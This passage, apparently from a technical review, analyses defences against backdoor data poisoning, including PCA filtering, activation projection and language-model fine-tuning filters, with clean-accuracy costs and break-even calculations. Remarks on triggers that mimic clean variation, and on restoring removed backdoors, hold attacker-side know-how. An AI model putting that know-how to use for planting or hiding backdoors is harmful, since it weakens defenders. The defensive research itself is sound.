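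Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the trigger's effect on an image classifier from clean images alone. For each class $k$, they find the smallest shift $s_k$ in the last hidden layer that would move every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(s_k + a_i) \ge 0$$

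The condition must hold for every other class $j$ and every clean image $i$, where $a_i$ is the image's activation vector and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the final layer's weights for classes $k$ and $j$. A backdoor should make the target class unusually easy to reach, so Iwahana and colleagues look for a class with an unusually small shift. They then fine-tune the network to classify images correctly despite the shift. A defender might instead use the shift as the direction for activation projection, though Iwahana and colleagues didn't test this.

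### Keeping only the clean directions

Another approach is to find the directions in which clean data vary and remove everything else. This doesn't require the trigger, but it fails when the trigger lies along those same directions. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, tested it on a mobile-network controller, applying the projection to its input measurements rather than its activations. The table shows how much of the trigger's length lay outside the clean directions, and how much of the performance lost to the attack the projection restored:

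| Attack | Trigger outside the clean directions | Performance restored |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

An attacker who knows about this defence could therefore design a trigger that resembles ordinary variation. An autoencoder, a network trained here to reconstruct clean measurements, restored at least 94% of the lost performance in all four attacks. Because it isn't limited to straight directions, it can correct combinations of measurements that a projection would leave unchanged.

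The measurements used to find the clean directions also have to be uncontaminated. When Uddin and colleagues contaminated 10% of them, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero.

### Can the backdoor come back?

Projecting out suspicious directions at run time leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the attack works again if someone runs the model without the projection. Editing the weights avoids this problem but may still leave enough of the backdoor for an attacker to restore it.

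Fu and Gao merged an edited adapter into its base model, then fine-tuned the result on five poisoned examples. One pass through the examples raised the ASR from 0% to 100%, while the same training left it at 0% in a model without the adapter. After a second pass, both models had an ASR of 100%. The remaining traces of the backdoor therefore made it faster to restore, but two passes were enough to install it without those traces.

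## How much clean accuracy does filtering cost?

In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, PCA filtering deleted thousands of clean images without measurably affecting overall accuracy. But CIFAR-10 has thousands of images in each of its ten equally large classes, so removing many of them probably does little harm. Filtering probably reduces accuracy more for small datasets, rare classes and unusual examples, and overall accuracy may not show the loss.

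### How many clean examples the filter deletes

The filter deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples from every class, but an attack with one target class puts poison in only one of them. Suppose there are $K$ classes, the defender correctly guesses that $p$ examples are poisoned, and the filter finds a share $R$ of them. The number of clean examples lost is then

$$1.5\,pK - Rp$$

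For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 clean images, this gives the following losses. The lower number in each range assumes the filter finds all the poison, and the higher number assumes it finds none.

| Poisoned images | Deleted per class | Clean images lost, every class filtered | Clean images lost, only target class filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 375 | 3,500 to 3,750 | 125 to 375 |
| 500 | 750 | 7,000 to 7,500 | 250 to 750 |
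| 1,000 | 1,500 | 14,000 to 15,000 | 500 to 1,500 |
| None, but the defender assumes 500 | 750 | 7,500 | 750 |

With 500 poisoned images, filtering removes 14% of the clean data even if it ranks the images perfectly. Most of that loss comes from the nine classes that contain no poison. A defender who knows the target class could lose as few as 250 clean images, or 0.5%.

The loss also grows with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class, so a defender who assumes 250 poisoned images would delete 375 from each class, or three quarters of the dataset.

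### Measured changes on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues measured accuracy on the 10,000 ordinary test images before filtering and again after retraining. In the 16 runs in their main table, the change ranged from a loss of 0.26 percentage points to a gain of 0.84. Their full results cover 36 runs, plus 16 in which they merged cats and dogs into one class:

| Experiment | Runs | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Range of changes |
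|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned images | 18 | 92.6% | 92.7% | −0.50 to +0.84 |
| 500 poisoned images | 18 | 92.6% | 92.7% | −0.41 to +0.72 |
| Cats and dogs merged | 16 | 94.1% | 94.2% | −0.27 to +0.50 |

The average accuracies after filtering in the first two rows are almost identical to the 92.67% of a network trained on clean data. Doubling the removal budget made no visible difference. The tables don't list how many clean images each run lost, but if Tran and colleagues followed their own algorithm, the number was at least 3,500 with 250 poisoned images and at least 7,000 with 500.

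For the VGG network, the change in clean accuracy ranged from −1.15 to +0.34 points. The largest loss may be a copying error. In that row, the clean accuracy and attack success rate after filtering are 92.24% and 0.20%, the same as in the ResNet table for the same attack with 250 images. Another VGG row repeats a pair of ResNet figures. The average change is close to zero with or without these two rows.

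Hayase and colleagues report that clean accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% for every defence they tested against pixel and sine-wave attacks, and between 91% and 92.5% for clean-label attacks. These ranges include runs in which almost all the images the PCA filter deleted were clean. However, they filtered only the target class, so they didn't measure the effect of also deleting images from the other nine classes.

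They are also consistent with a large loss of accuracy within the target class. In one clean-label attack with 250 poisoned images, the PCA filter deleted 375 images, of which only 47 were poisoned. The other 328 were ordinary deer images, nearly 7% of the class. If the retrained network's accuracy on deer had fallen by five points, overall accuracy would have fallen by only half a point, which could easily go unnoticed in a range 1.5 points wide.

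For comparison, the reported average loss from activation projection on CIFAR-10 was 1.24 points.

### Telling a small loss from noise

A small change in accuracy can come from the choice of test images. If a network's true accuracy is $a$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 92.67% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. Most of the accuracy changes in the CIFAR-10 experiments were about this size or smaller.

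This formula describes one network, but a before-and-after comparison tests two networks on the same images. Only images that exactly one of the networks classifies correctly affect the difference. If $b$ images are classified correctly only before filtering and $c$ only afterwards, the loss is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Suppose that, on 10,000 images, filtering causes 300 new mistakes and corrects 270 old ones. The measured loss is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.24, so it could well be due to chance.

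Training adds further variation, because a network starts from random weights and sees the data in a random order. Before filtering, Tran and colleagues trained 36 networks on the same 50,000 clean images, plus a few hundred poisoned ones. The networks' clean accuracy still ranged from 92.17% to 93.25%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. If filtering had no effect, accuracy before and after it would typically differ by about 0.32 points, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times that standard deviation. The actual changes had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, so ordinary variation between training runs can explain all of them.

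Averaging over many runs makes smaller effects detectable. Across the 36 runs, accuracy rose by about 0.1 points on average, with a standard error of 0.05, so an average loss of even 0.1 points is unlikely in these experiments. With a single pair of networks, a researcher can reliably detect only a loss of about 0.6 points or more, and would need about 17 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 points.

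Comparing a filtered network with a poisoned one can hide part of the accuracy lost to filtering, because removing mislabelled images may improve accuracy. A better baseline is a network trained on the clean data alone, with its accuracy averaged over as many runs as the filtered network's. Tran and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for such a network.

### Which examples the filter deletes

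Deleting images at random mostly removes ones that resemble many others, so the network can still learn nearly as much from the rest. A PCA filter instead deletes the highest-scoring images, which are the unusual examples when a class contains no poison.

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 birds in the training data are ostriches, and their activations lie far from those of other birds. By the covariance formula, they add as much variance as 250 poisoned images at the same distance, so the filter cannot distinguish them from poison. If it may remove up to 750 images, it could delete every ostrich.

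If ostriches are equally common among the test images, there are 50 of them. A network that misclassified 10 before filtering might misclassify 40 afterwards. Its accuracy on ostriches would fall from 80% to 20%, but its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points, about as much as it varies from one training run to the next.

Tran and colleagues came closest to testing this in their experiment with cats and dogs, but the test was mild. Cats and dogs each made up half of the merged class, so the class average lay between them and neither group stood out as unusual. Thousands of each remained after filtering. A small group of unusual animals in a large class would have been a much harder test for the filter.

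Clean subgroups also cause problems for other detectors. Hou and colleagues found that clean images often form several small, stable clusters, which can interfere with FLARE's detection of poisoned images.

Which images a filter deletes may matter as much as how many. Khaddaj and colleagues' filter looks for groups of images that strongly influence one another. When it deleted 10% of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, whereas deleting about 15% with a PCA filter apparently did not reduce accuracy. The comparison is only suggestive, because Khaddaj and colleagues used smaller networks and their filter ranked the whole dataset together, so it could remove many more images from some classes than from others.

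To separate the effect of losing unusual examples from the effect of having less data, researchers could randomly delete as many images from each class as the filter removed, retrain, and compare this network with the one trained on filtered data. They could also report accuracy for each class and for the test images with the highest outlier scores, where filtering should reduce accuracy most.

Such measurements need more test data, though. At an accuracy of 92.67%, the standard error for a class with 1,000 test images is 0.8 points. For the 50 ostriches, at an accuracy of 80%, it is 5.7 points.

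### Rare classes in tabular data

Removing an equal number of examples from every class is particularly risky when some classes are small. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested the PCA filter on tabular data such as census records, bank customers and card payments. The attack turns each category, such as a job title, into a number based on how often that category occurs. It then searches for one set of changes that pushes any record towards the target class while keeping the record's values close to common ones.

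The researchers poisoned 2% of each dataset and gave the filter the exact rate, which they describe as the setting least favourable to the attacker. The filter failed in more than 75% of cases (over 78% in the paper's introduction), although it found most of the poison in a small bank marketing dataset. The poison became harder to find when they based the trigger only on records that already resembled the target class.

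Tajalli and colleagues also say that the filter reduced clean accuracy. Outlier scores in the target class usually looked like those in the other classes, so the filter deleted just as many records from classes that contained no poison. They don't give a figure for the loss, but the sizes of the classes suggest it could be severe.

One dataset describes types of forest in seven classes, which make up 49%, 36%, 6%, 3.7%, 3%, 1.7% and 0.6% of the records. Of about 465,000 training records, 9,296 were poisoned. The usual removal budget is 1.5 times that number, or 13,944 records per class, which is 3% of the whole training set. Deleting that many from every class removes only 6% of the largest class, but about half of the third-largest and four fifths of the fourth-largest. It removes the three smallest classes almost entirely, so the retrained model can't learn to predict them.

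In the card-payment dataset, only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent. A budget of 3% of the dataset would delete every fraudulent payment, even if the fraud class also contained all the poison. A model that then labelled every payment as legitimate would still be 99.8% accurate. The models that Tajalli and colleagues trained on clean data scored between 99.87% and 99.95%, so losing all ability to detect fraud would lower measured accuracy by at most 0.15 points.

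Deleting the same percentage of each class, instead of the same number, would avoid the worst of this but leave most of the poison in a small target class. In the card-payment example, if fraud is the target class, poisoned records outnumber real fraud by about ten to one, so deleting 3% of the class would hardly affect the attack.

Training noise also depends on the type of model. With 2% of the forest data poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and XGBoost, which combines decision trees, once for each target class. All the models scored noticeably higher for one target class. Across the others, TabNet's clean accuracy ranged from 91.1% to 94.8%, while XGBoost scored 96.5% every time. The test set was so large that choosing different test records would have changed these figures by less than 0.1 percentage points. A two-point drop after filtering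 would therefore be strong evidence of damage for XGBoost, but weak evidence for a single TabNet model. However, XGBoost has no hidden activations for a PCA filter to examine.

### Filtering fine-tuning data for a language model

Tests on a language model found a clearer loss of clean accuracy, though with a different kind of filter. *GradSentry* compares several defences on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on four question-and-answer datasets. Four attacks each poisoned 10% of the training data, and without a defence their attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from about 50% to 99.5%.

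One of the defences, CUBE, reduces hidden activations to fewer dimensions and clusters them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. It doesn't score examples along a principal component, so its results show how much a filter based on activations can reduce clean accuracy, but they don't measure the effect of the PCA filter.

CUBE reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 16 settings. Clean accuracy changed by −4.92 to +0.81 points compared with no defence, with an average loss of 1.8 points. It fell in 14 of the 16 settings, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

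The likely reason is the large number of clean examples that CUBE deleted. The paper reports recall $R$ and the F1 score $F$. These two numbers are enough to work out precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, and from it the share of the data that a filter flagged:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{FR}{2R-F}, \qquad \text{share flagged} = \frac{\varepsilon R}{\text{precision}}$$

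Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the whole dataset. On WebQA, a set of web-search questions, CUBE typically had a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 52%. Its precision was therefore about 35%, so it flagged 28% of the data to find the 10% that was poisoned.

The table gives the share of clean examples deleted, calculated in this way, and the average change in accuracy over the four attacks. It also includes GradSentry, the paper's own gradient-based method:

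| Dataset | Clean examples deleted, CUBE | Accuracy change, CUBE | Clean examples deleted, GradSentry | Accuracy change, GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20–23% | −3.2 | 8–10% | −0.6 |
| FreebaseQA | 34–38% | −1.6 | under 0.1% | −0.2 |
| CoQA | 22–48% | −1.3 | under 0.1% | +0.7 |
| NQ | 9–42% | −1.2 | 0.5–0.6% | +0.1 |

GradSentry also reduced the ASR to 0% in every setting, but its average change in accuracy was almost zero. Stopping these attacks therefore doesn't require the accuracy loss seen with CUBE.

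On NQ, accuracy fell further when CUBE deleted more clean examples. It fell by at most 0.45 points in the two attacks where CUBE deleted about 9% of them, by 1.7 points where it deleted 35%, and by 2.5 points where it deleted 42%. But the amount deleted doesn't explain the differences between datasets. CUBE deleted a smaller share of WebQA than of FreebaseQA, yet accuracy fell twice as much on WebQA. Each WebQA example may have mattered more because the dataset had only 3,401 training examples, compared with 5,000 in the others. CUBE may also have deleted more of the unusual questions in WebQA.

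The individual accuracy figures are noisy. They are consistent with test sets of about 2,000 questions for three of the datasets and 498 for CoQA, which give standard errors of about 1 and 2 points respectively. CUBE's only gain, 0.81 points on CoQA, amounts to four more correct answers.

Another result shows that a single run can mislead. GraCeFul, a filter that clusters gradients, had perfect recall and F1 against one attack on FreebaseQA, so it removed all the poisoned examples and no clean ones. Yet accuracy was 7.7 points lower than without a defence. In the same setting, GradSentry left almost the same training data, and accuracy rose slightly. The drop must have come from something other than lost data, such as an unlucky training run or an error in the table.

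All three filters lowered accuracy less than the two defences in the comparison that leave the training data unchanged. ONION, which removes suspicious words from a prompt, lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points. CleanGen, which intervenes while the model writes its answer, lowered it by 28.

The paper also ran the filters on datasets without any poison. CUBE still deleted 27% of the examples on average and 43% of CoQA, while GraCeFul deleted 21% on average and GradSentry 3%. A PCA filter with the usual budget would also remove 15% of a clean dataset if the defender assumed that 10% of the examples were poisoned, and more if it applied that budget to each of several classes.

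## When is the loss worth paying in a deployed system?

A company that filters its training data pays for any loss of accuracy on every ordinary input, whether or not the data contained poison. It gains only if the data contained a backdoor, someone tries to use it, and the filter has made it work less often. Filtering is worthwhile when

$$q\,r\,L > n\,\delta\,c$$

On the left, $q$ is the chance that the data contain a working backdoor that someone later uses, $r$ is how much filtering lowers the attack success rate (ASR), and $L$ is the damage the attacker would do if the trigger worked every time. On the right, $n$ is the number of ordinary decisions the model makes, $\delta$ is the loss of clean accuracy, and $c$ is the average damage from an error.

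Suppose the model makes a million decisions before the company replaces it, an average error costs one dollar, and filtering lowers clean accuracy by half a percentage point. The filtered model makes 5,000 extra errors, which cost 5,000 dollars. If $q$ is 1% and filtering lowers the ASR by 90 points, the filter is worth using when $L$ is above about 560,000 dollars. If filtering lowers the ASR by only 5 points, $L$ has to be above 10 million dollars.

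The table gives the break-even value of $L$, in dollars, for other losses of accuracy, with $q$ held at 1%. If $q$ were 0.1%, the figures in the last three columns would be ten times as large.

| Loss of clean accuracy | Cost of extra errors | Break-even, r = 0.9 | Break-even, r = 0.5 | Break-even, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1,000 | 110,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 0.5 points | 5,000 | 560,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
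| 1 point | 10,000 | 1.1 million | 2 million | 20 million |
| 2 points | 20,000 | 2.2 million | 4 million | 40 million |

In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, the average loss was too small to measure, so the right-hand side would be close to zero. A company with a smaller or less balanced dataset can't assume its loss would be that small. It may also have trouble measuring the loss, since comparing one pair of networks on 10,000 images can't reliably detect a drop of half a percentage point.

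### Expensive errors and repeated attempts

An average cost per error can hide the most expensive mistakes. In the card-payment data from the previous section, filtering could delete every example of fraud. A model trained on the filtered data would then miss all 2,000 frauds in a million payments. A clean model with 99.95% accuracy makes 500 errors on the same payments, so it must catch at least 1,500 of the frauds.

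Overall accuracy falls by 0.15 points, which costs the company 1,500 dollars if each error costs one dollar. But if each missed fraud costs 100 dollars, the company loses at least 150,000 dollars. It is safer to estimate the loss for each class separately, using the cost of errors in that class, and then add the results.

The rule also assumes that halving the ASR halves the damage, which isn't true if an attacker can keep trying. In one of the attacks that Hayase and colleagues tested, filtering cut the ASR from at least 94% to 35.7%. If attempts succeed independently, the chance that at least one of five works after filtering is $1-(1-0.357)^5$, or 89%. The filter therefore lowers the chance of success over five attempts by about 11 points, compared with at least 58 points for a single attempt.

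### Estimating the chance of a backdoor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says in its guide AI 100-2 that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The guide describes three documented cases. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family.

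All three attacks relied on the system learning continuously from new data, so $q$ is probably higher for a model that a company keeps retraining on user submissions. But NIST doesn't describe any of these attacks as using a hidden trigger, so they provide little evidence of how common backdoors are. A successful backdoor is also less likely to be discovered than a chatbot that posts offensive messages, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that $q$ is small.

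### Estimating the benefit

A company without the trigger can't measure $r$ on its own data, and it doesn't know the target class or the poisoning rate. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le and colleagues avoid needing the poisoning rate by deleting a fixed percentage of the data.

This makes the filter usable, but not necessarily effective. The ASR fell from 100% to about 73% on average across all their settings and attacks, so a defender who chose a setting at random would have had an $r$ of about 0.27. In the half-point example, the break-even damage would then be about 1.9 million dollars.

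A company could also average $r$ over the kinds of attack it considers plausible. If half are simple attacks with an $r$ of 0.9 and half are subtle ones with an $r$ of 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the break-even damage is about 1.1 million dollars. But an attacker who expects a PCA filter will choose the subtle kind, so the true average $r$ is probably lower. It could be negative, since the ASR sometimes rose after filtering, although chance may explain those cases.

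Overestimating $r$ can do more harm than the lost accuracy. Suppose employees check some of the model's decisions and would stop half of an attacker's attempts. If the company drops these checks because it thinks the data are now clean, but the filter has lowered the ASR only from 100% to 95%, the expected damage from a backdoor rises from 50% to 95% of $L$.

### The cost of training twice

A company that would have trained on the suspect data anyway needs one extra training run to use the filter. If that run costs $T$, the rule becomes

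$$q\,r\,L > n\,\delta\,c + T$$

For a small model, $T$ is minor. Le and colleagues used 1,260 hours on NVIDIA A100 processors to test 252 combinations of attack and filter setting, or about five hours each. For a large model, the second run can be the main cost. If that run costs 50,000 dollars and $r$ is 0.9, the break-even damage in the half-point example rises from 560,000 dollars to about 6.1 million.

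How the cost of the accuracy loss compares with the cost of the extra run depends on how long the company uses the model. Over 100 million decisions, the half-point loss costs 500,000 dollars, and the extra run costs a tenth as much. If the company retrains the model every week, it has to pay for the extra run every week.

### Is a one-point loss acceptable?

Researchers sometimes treat a loss of up to one percentage point as acceptable. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhao and Wressnegger, in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, graded defences on this scale:

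| Grade | Loss of clean accuracy | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | Up to 1 point | Up to 10% |
| Mediocre | 1 to 5 points | 10% to 50% |
| Failed | 5 points or more | 50% or more |

They don't justify these limits by the harm that a loss of accuracy would do in use. They were also presenting their own defence, ABCS, which trains on the examples that a network remains most uncertain about over many passes through the data. ABCS received no failing grade against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, while each of the five rival defences, which did not include the PCA filter, received at least one.

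A one-point loss in accuracy can be small or very large, depending on the task. On CIFAR-10, where a clean network is 92.67% accurate, it means about 14% more errors. For the digit-reading network that Gu and colleagues attacked, which started at 99.5%, the number of errors would triple. If only 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a fraud detector could lose all ability to detect fraud while its accuracy fell by no more than one point.

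The limit on the ASR is also loose when attackers can try repeatedly. At an ASR of 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a stricter default limit of 1% in its functions for repairing a poisoned model. At that rate, the same ten attempts would have a chance of just under 10%.

The one-point limit is convenient for comparing defences in research, because comparing a single pair of networks is usually enough to detect a loss of that size on CIFAR-10. NIST offers a better principle for deciding whether to use a defence. In its discussion of differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model, it advises weighing robustness against accuracy in each application.

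### Official guidance and software

NIST is cautious about filters that examine hidden activations. In its guide, NIST reports that they have worked for convolutional networks, the type of image network used in most early experiments. However, they work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the poison is stealthy. The guide also cites work by Severi and others in which spectral signatures and activation clustering failed against clean-label poisoning of malware classifiers. Such attacks are realistic because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, which labels it with antivirus software.

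OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, includes both methods in its advice on detecting poisoned data. It recommends setting the thresholds by experiment and testing detectors on data with known poison. It also warns that false positives can remove rare but valid examples and reduce accuracy. The guide recommends relying on other controls where anomaly detection keeps failing to separate poison from clean data.

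Reject on Negative Impact, one of the methods on OWASP's list, seems poorly suited to backdoors. It excludes a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. Poisoned examples usually have almost no effect on accuracy on clean inputs, so most would probably pass.

For language models, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* gives the more general advice to filter out adversarial data with anomaly detection, but doesn't name a method. It refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which lists the attack as technique AML.T0020, "Poison Training Data". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's top-ten list of language model risks.

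The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation for activation clustering includes a warning about the defence's limitations and a link to Tan and Shokri's attack. The entry for the PCA filter has no such warning, although the same attack defeated it and its default settings delete about half of every class.

### Testing the filter with a planted backdoor

A company can estimate $r$ and $\delta$ by attacking a copy of its own data:

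1. Add examples with a known trigger to the copy.
2. Train a network on it and measure the ASR and clean accuracy.
3. Run the filter with the settings planned for the real data, retrain, and measure both again.
4. Repeat with other triggers, target classes and amounts of poison, and average the results over several training runs.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains poisoning attacks as well as defences, so the company can use it to create the test triggers. If the company labels which examples are poisoned, the toolbox's filters can also count how many poisoned and clean examples they flagged. The company still has to retrain the model to measure $r$.

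The company should use the copy only for testing. If it planted the trigger in the real data, the planted examples could pull the top principal component towards themselves, and the filter might miss an attacker's poison that it would otherwise have found.

If the filter can't stop a simple coloured patch in a test, the company has little reason to expect it to stop a subtler trigger. Success against the patch is weaker evidence, because an attacker may have used a trigger that the company didn't test.

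### Deleting fewer clean examples

Filtering only a suspicious class can reduce the accuracy loss considerably. Suppose the loss falls from 0.5 points to 0.05, and the company identifies the right class 80% of the time. Then $r$ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, but the break-even damage falls from about 560,000 dollars to about 70,000. The target class still loses as many images as before, so rare kinds of example within it remain at risk.

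Human review can recover some of those examples. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for deleting the most unusual examples automatically and a lower one for sending moderately unusual examples to a person. At ten seconds an image, checking 750 images takes about two hours, and checking 7,500 takes about 21. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can arrange the images in each cluster into a mosaic, which should make the review faster.

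A reviewer would easily spot an airplane labelled "bird" and could put a real ostrich back into the data. But review works badly for clean-label poison. Professional annotators missed over 86% of it in the experiment by Han and colleagues. If a filter caught 90% of such poison and reviewers restored every image that looked normal, less than 13% of the poison would stay out of the training data. Reviewers therefore need a reason beyond a correct label to restore an image, such as a trustworthy source.

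### Controlling where the data come from

Checking where the data came from reduces $q$ without lowering accuracy. It also works against triggers that leave no visible trace in the activations. NIST recommends access controls, records of the data's origin, and checks that nobody has altered the data, though it gives this advice for targeted poisoning, a related attack on particular inputs.

These controls can reduce the benefit of filtering below its cost. Suppose $L$ is one million dollars, $q$ is 1%, $r$ is 0.9, and the accuracy loss costs 5,000 dollars. The filter prevents 9,000 dollars of expected damage, so it is worth using. If better control of the data halves $q$, the filter prevents only 4,500 dollars of expected damage, which is less than it costs.

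OWASP recommends storing a hash for each item in a dataset. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This helps with datasets such as LAION-400M, which store web addresses instead of images. A hash computed when the dataset was built would reveal that an attacker had since replaced an image, but not that the original image already contained a trigger.

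The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also has a detector that uses each example's origin to look for suspicious sources. By default it compares models' accuracy, so it has the same weakness against backdoors as Reject on Negative Impact. Records of origin are still useful after an attack. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible.

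### Using another defence

Some defences offer a guarantee that PCA filters lack, but they can lose a lot of clean accuracy. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and predicts the label that gets the most votes. One poisoned example can affect only one model, and changing that model's vote narrows the gap between the top two labels by at most two. Adding $p$ examples therefore cannot change the prediction if the winning label leads by more than $2p$ votes. Protecting a prediction against 250 poisoned images would require more than 500 models. On CIFAR-10, each model would train on fewer than 100 images, and accuracy would probably be very poor.

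In *CSC*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the suspected poison but give it a new label that doesn't correspond to any real class. They look for unusual clusters in the activations early in training, relabel the images in those clusters, and fine-tune the network to link the trigger to the new label. They report an average ASR near zero and little loss of accuracy against twelve attacks on four datasets.

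If the same link holds after deployment, a triggered input would get the artificial label, which the company could treat as an alarm. But the method depends on poison forming separate clusters, which adaptive attacks try to prevent. Mistakenly relabeling a clean image could also do more harm than deleting it, because the network would learn to give similar clean images the artificial label.

In a 2025 presentation that NIST published, Vassilev warned that open models create an opportunity for backdoor poisoning. When a company gets a model from someone else without the training data, OWASP suggests removing neurons the model doesn't need for its ordinary task, or fine-tuning the model on clean data.

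Selective amnesia, a fine-tuning method, first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets both the backdoor and its normal task. Training on correctly labelled data then restores the normal task. According to OWASP, the method can work with clean data equal to 0.1% of the original training set, and on MNIST it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch.

OWASP also recommends asking suppliers to sign their models cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the model since the supplier signed it, but the model could already have contained a backdoor by then.
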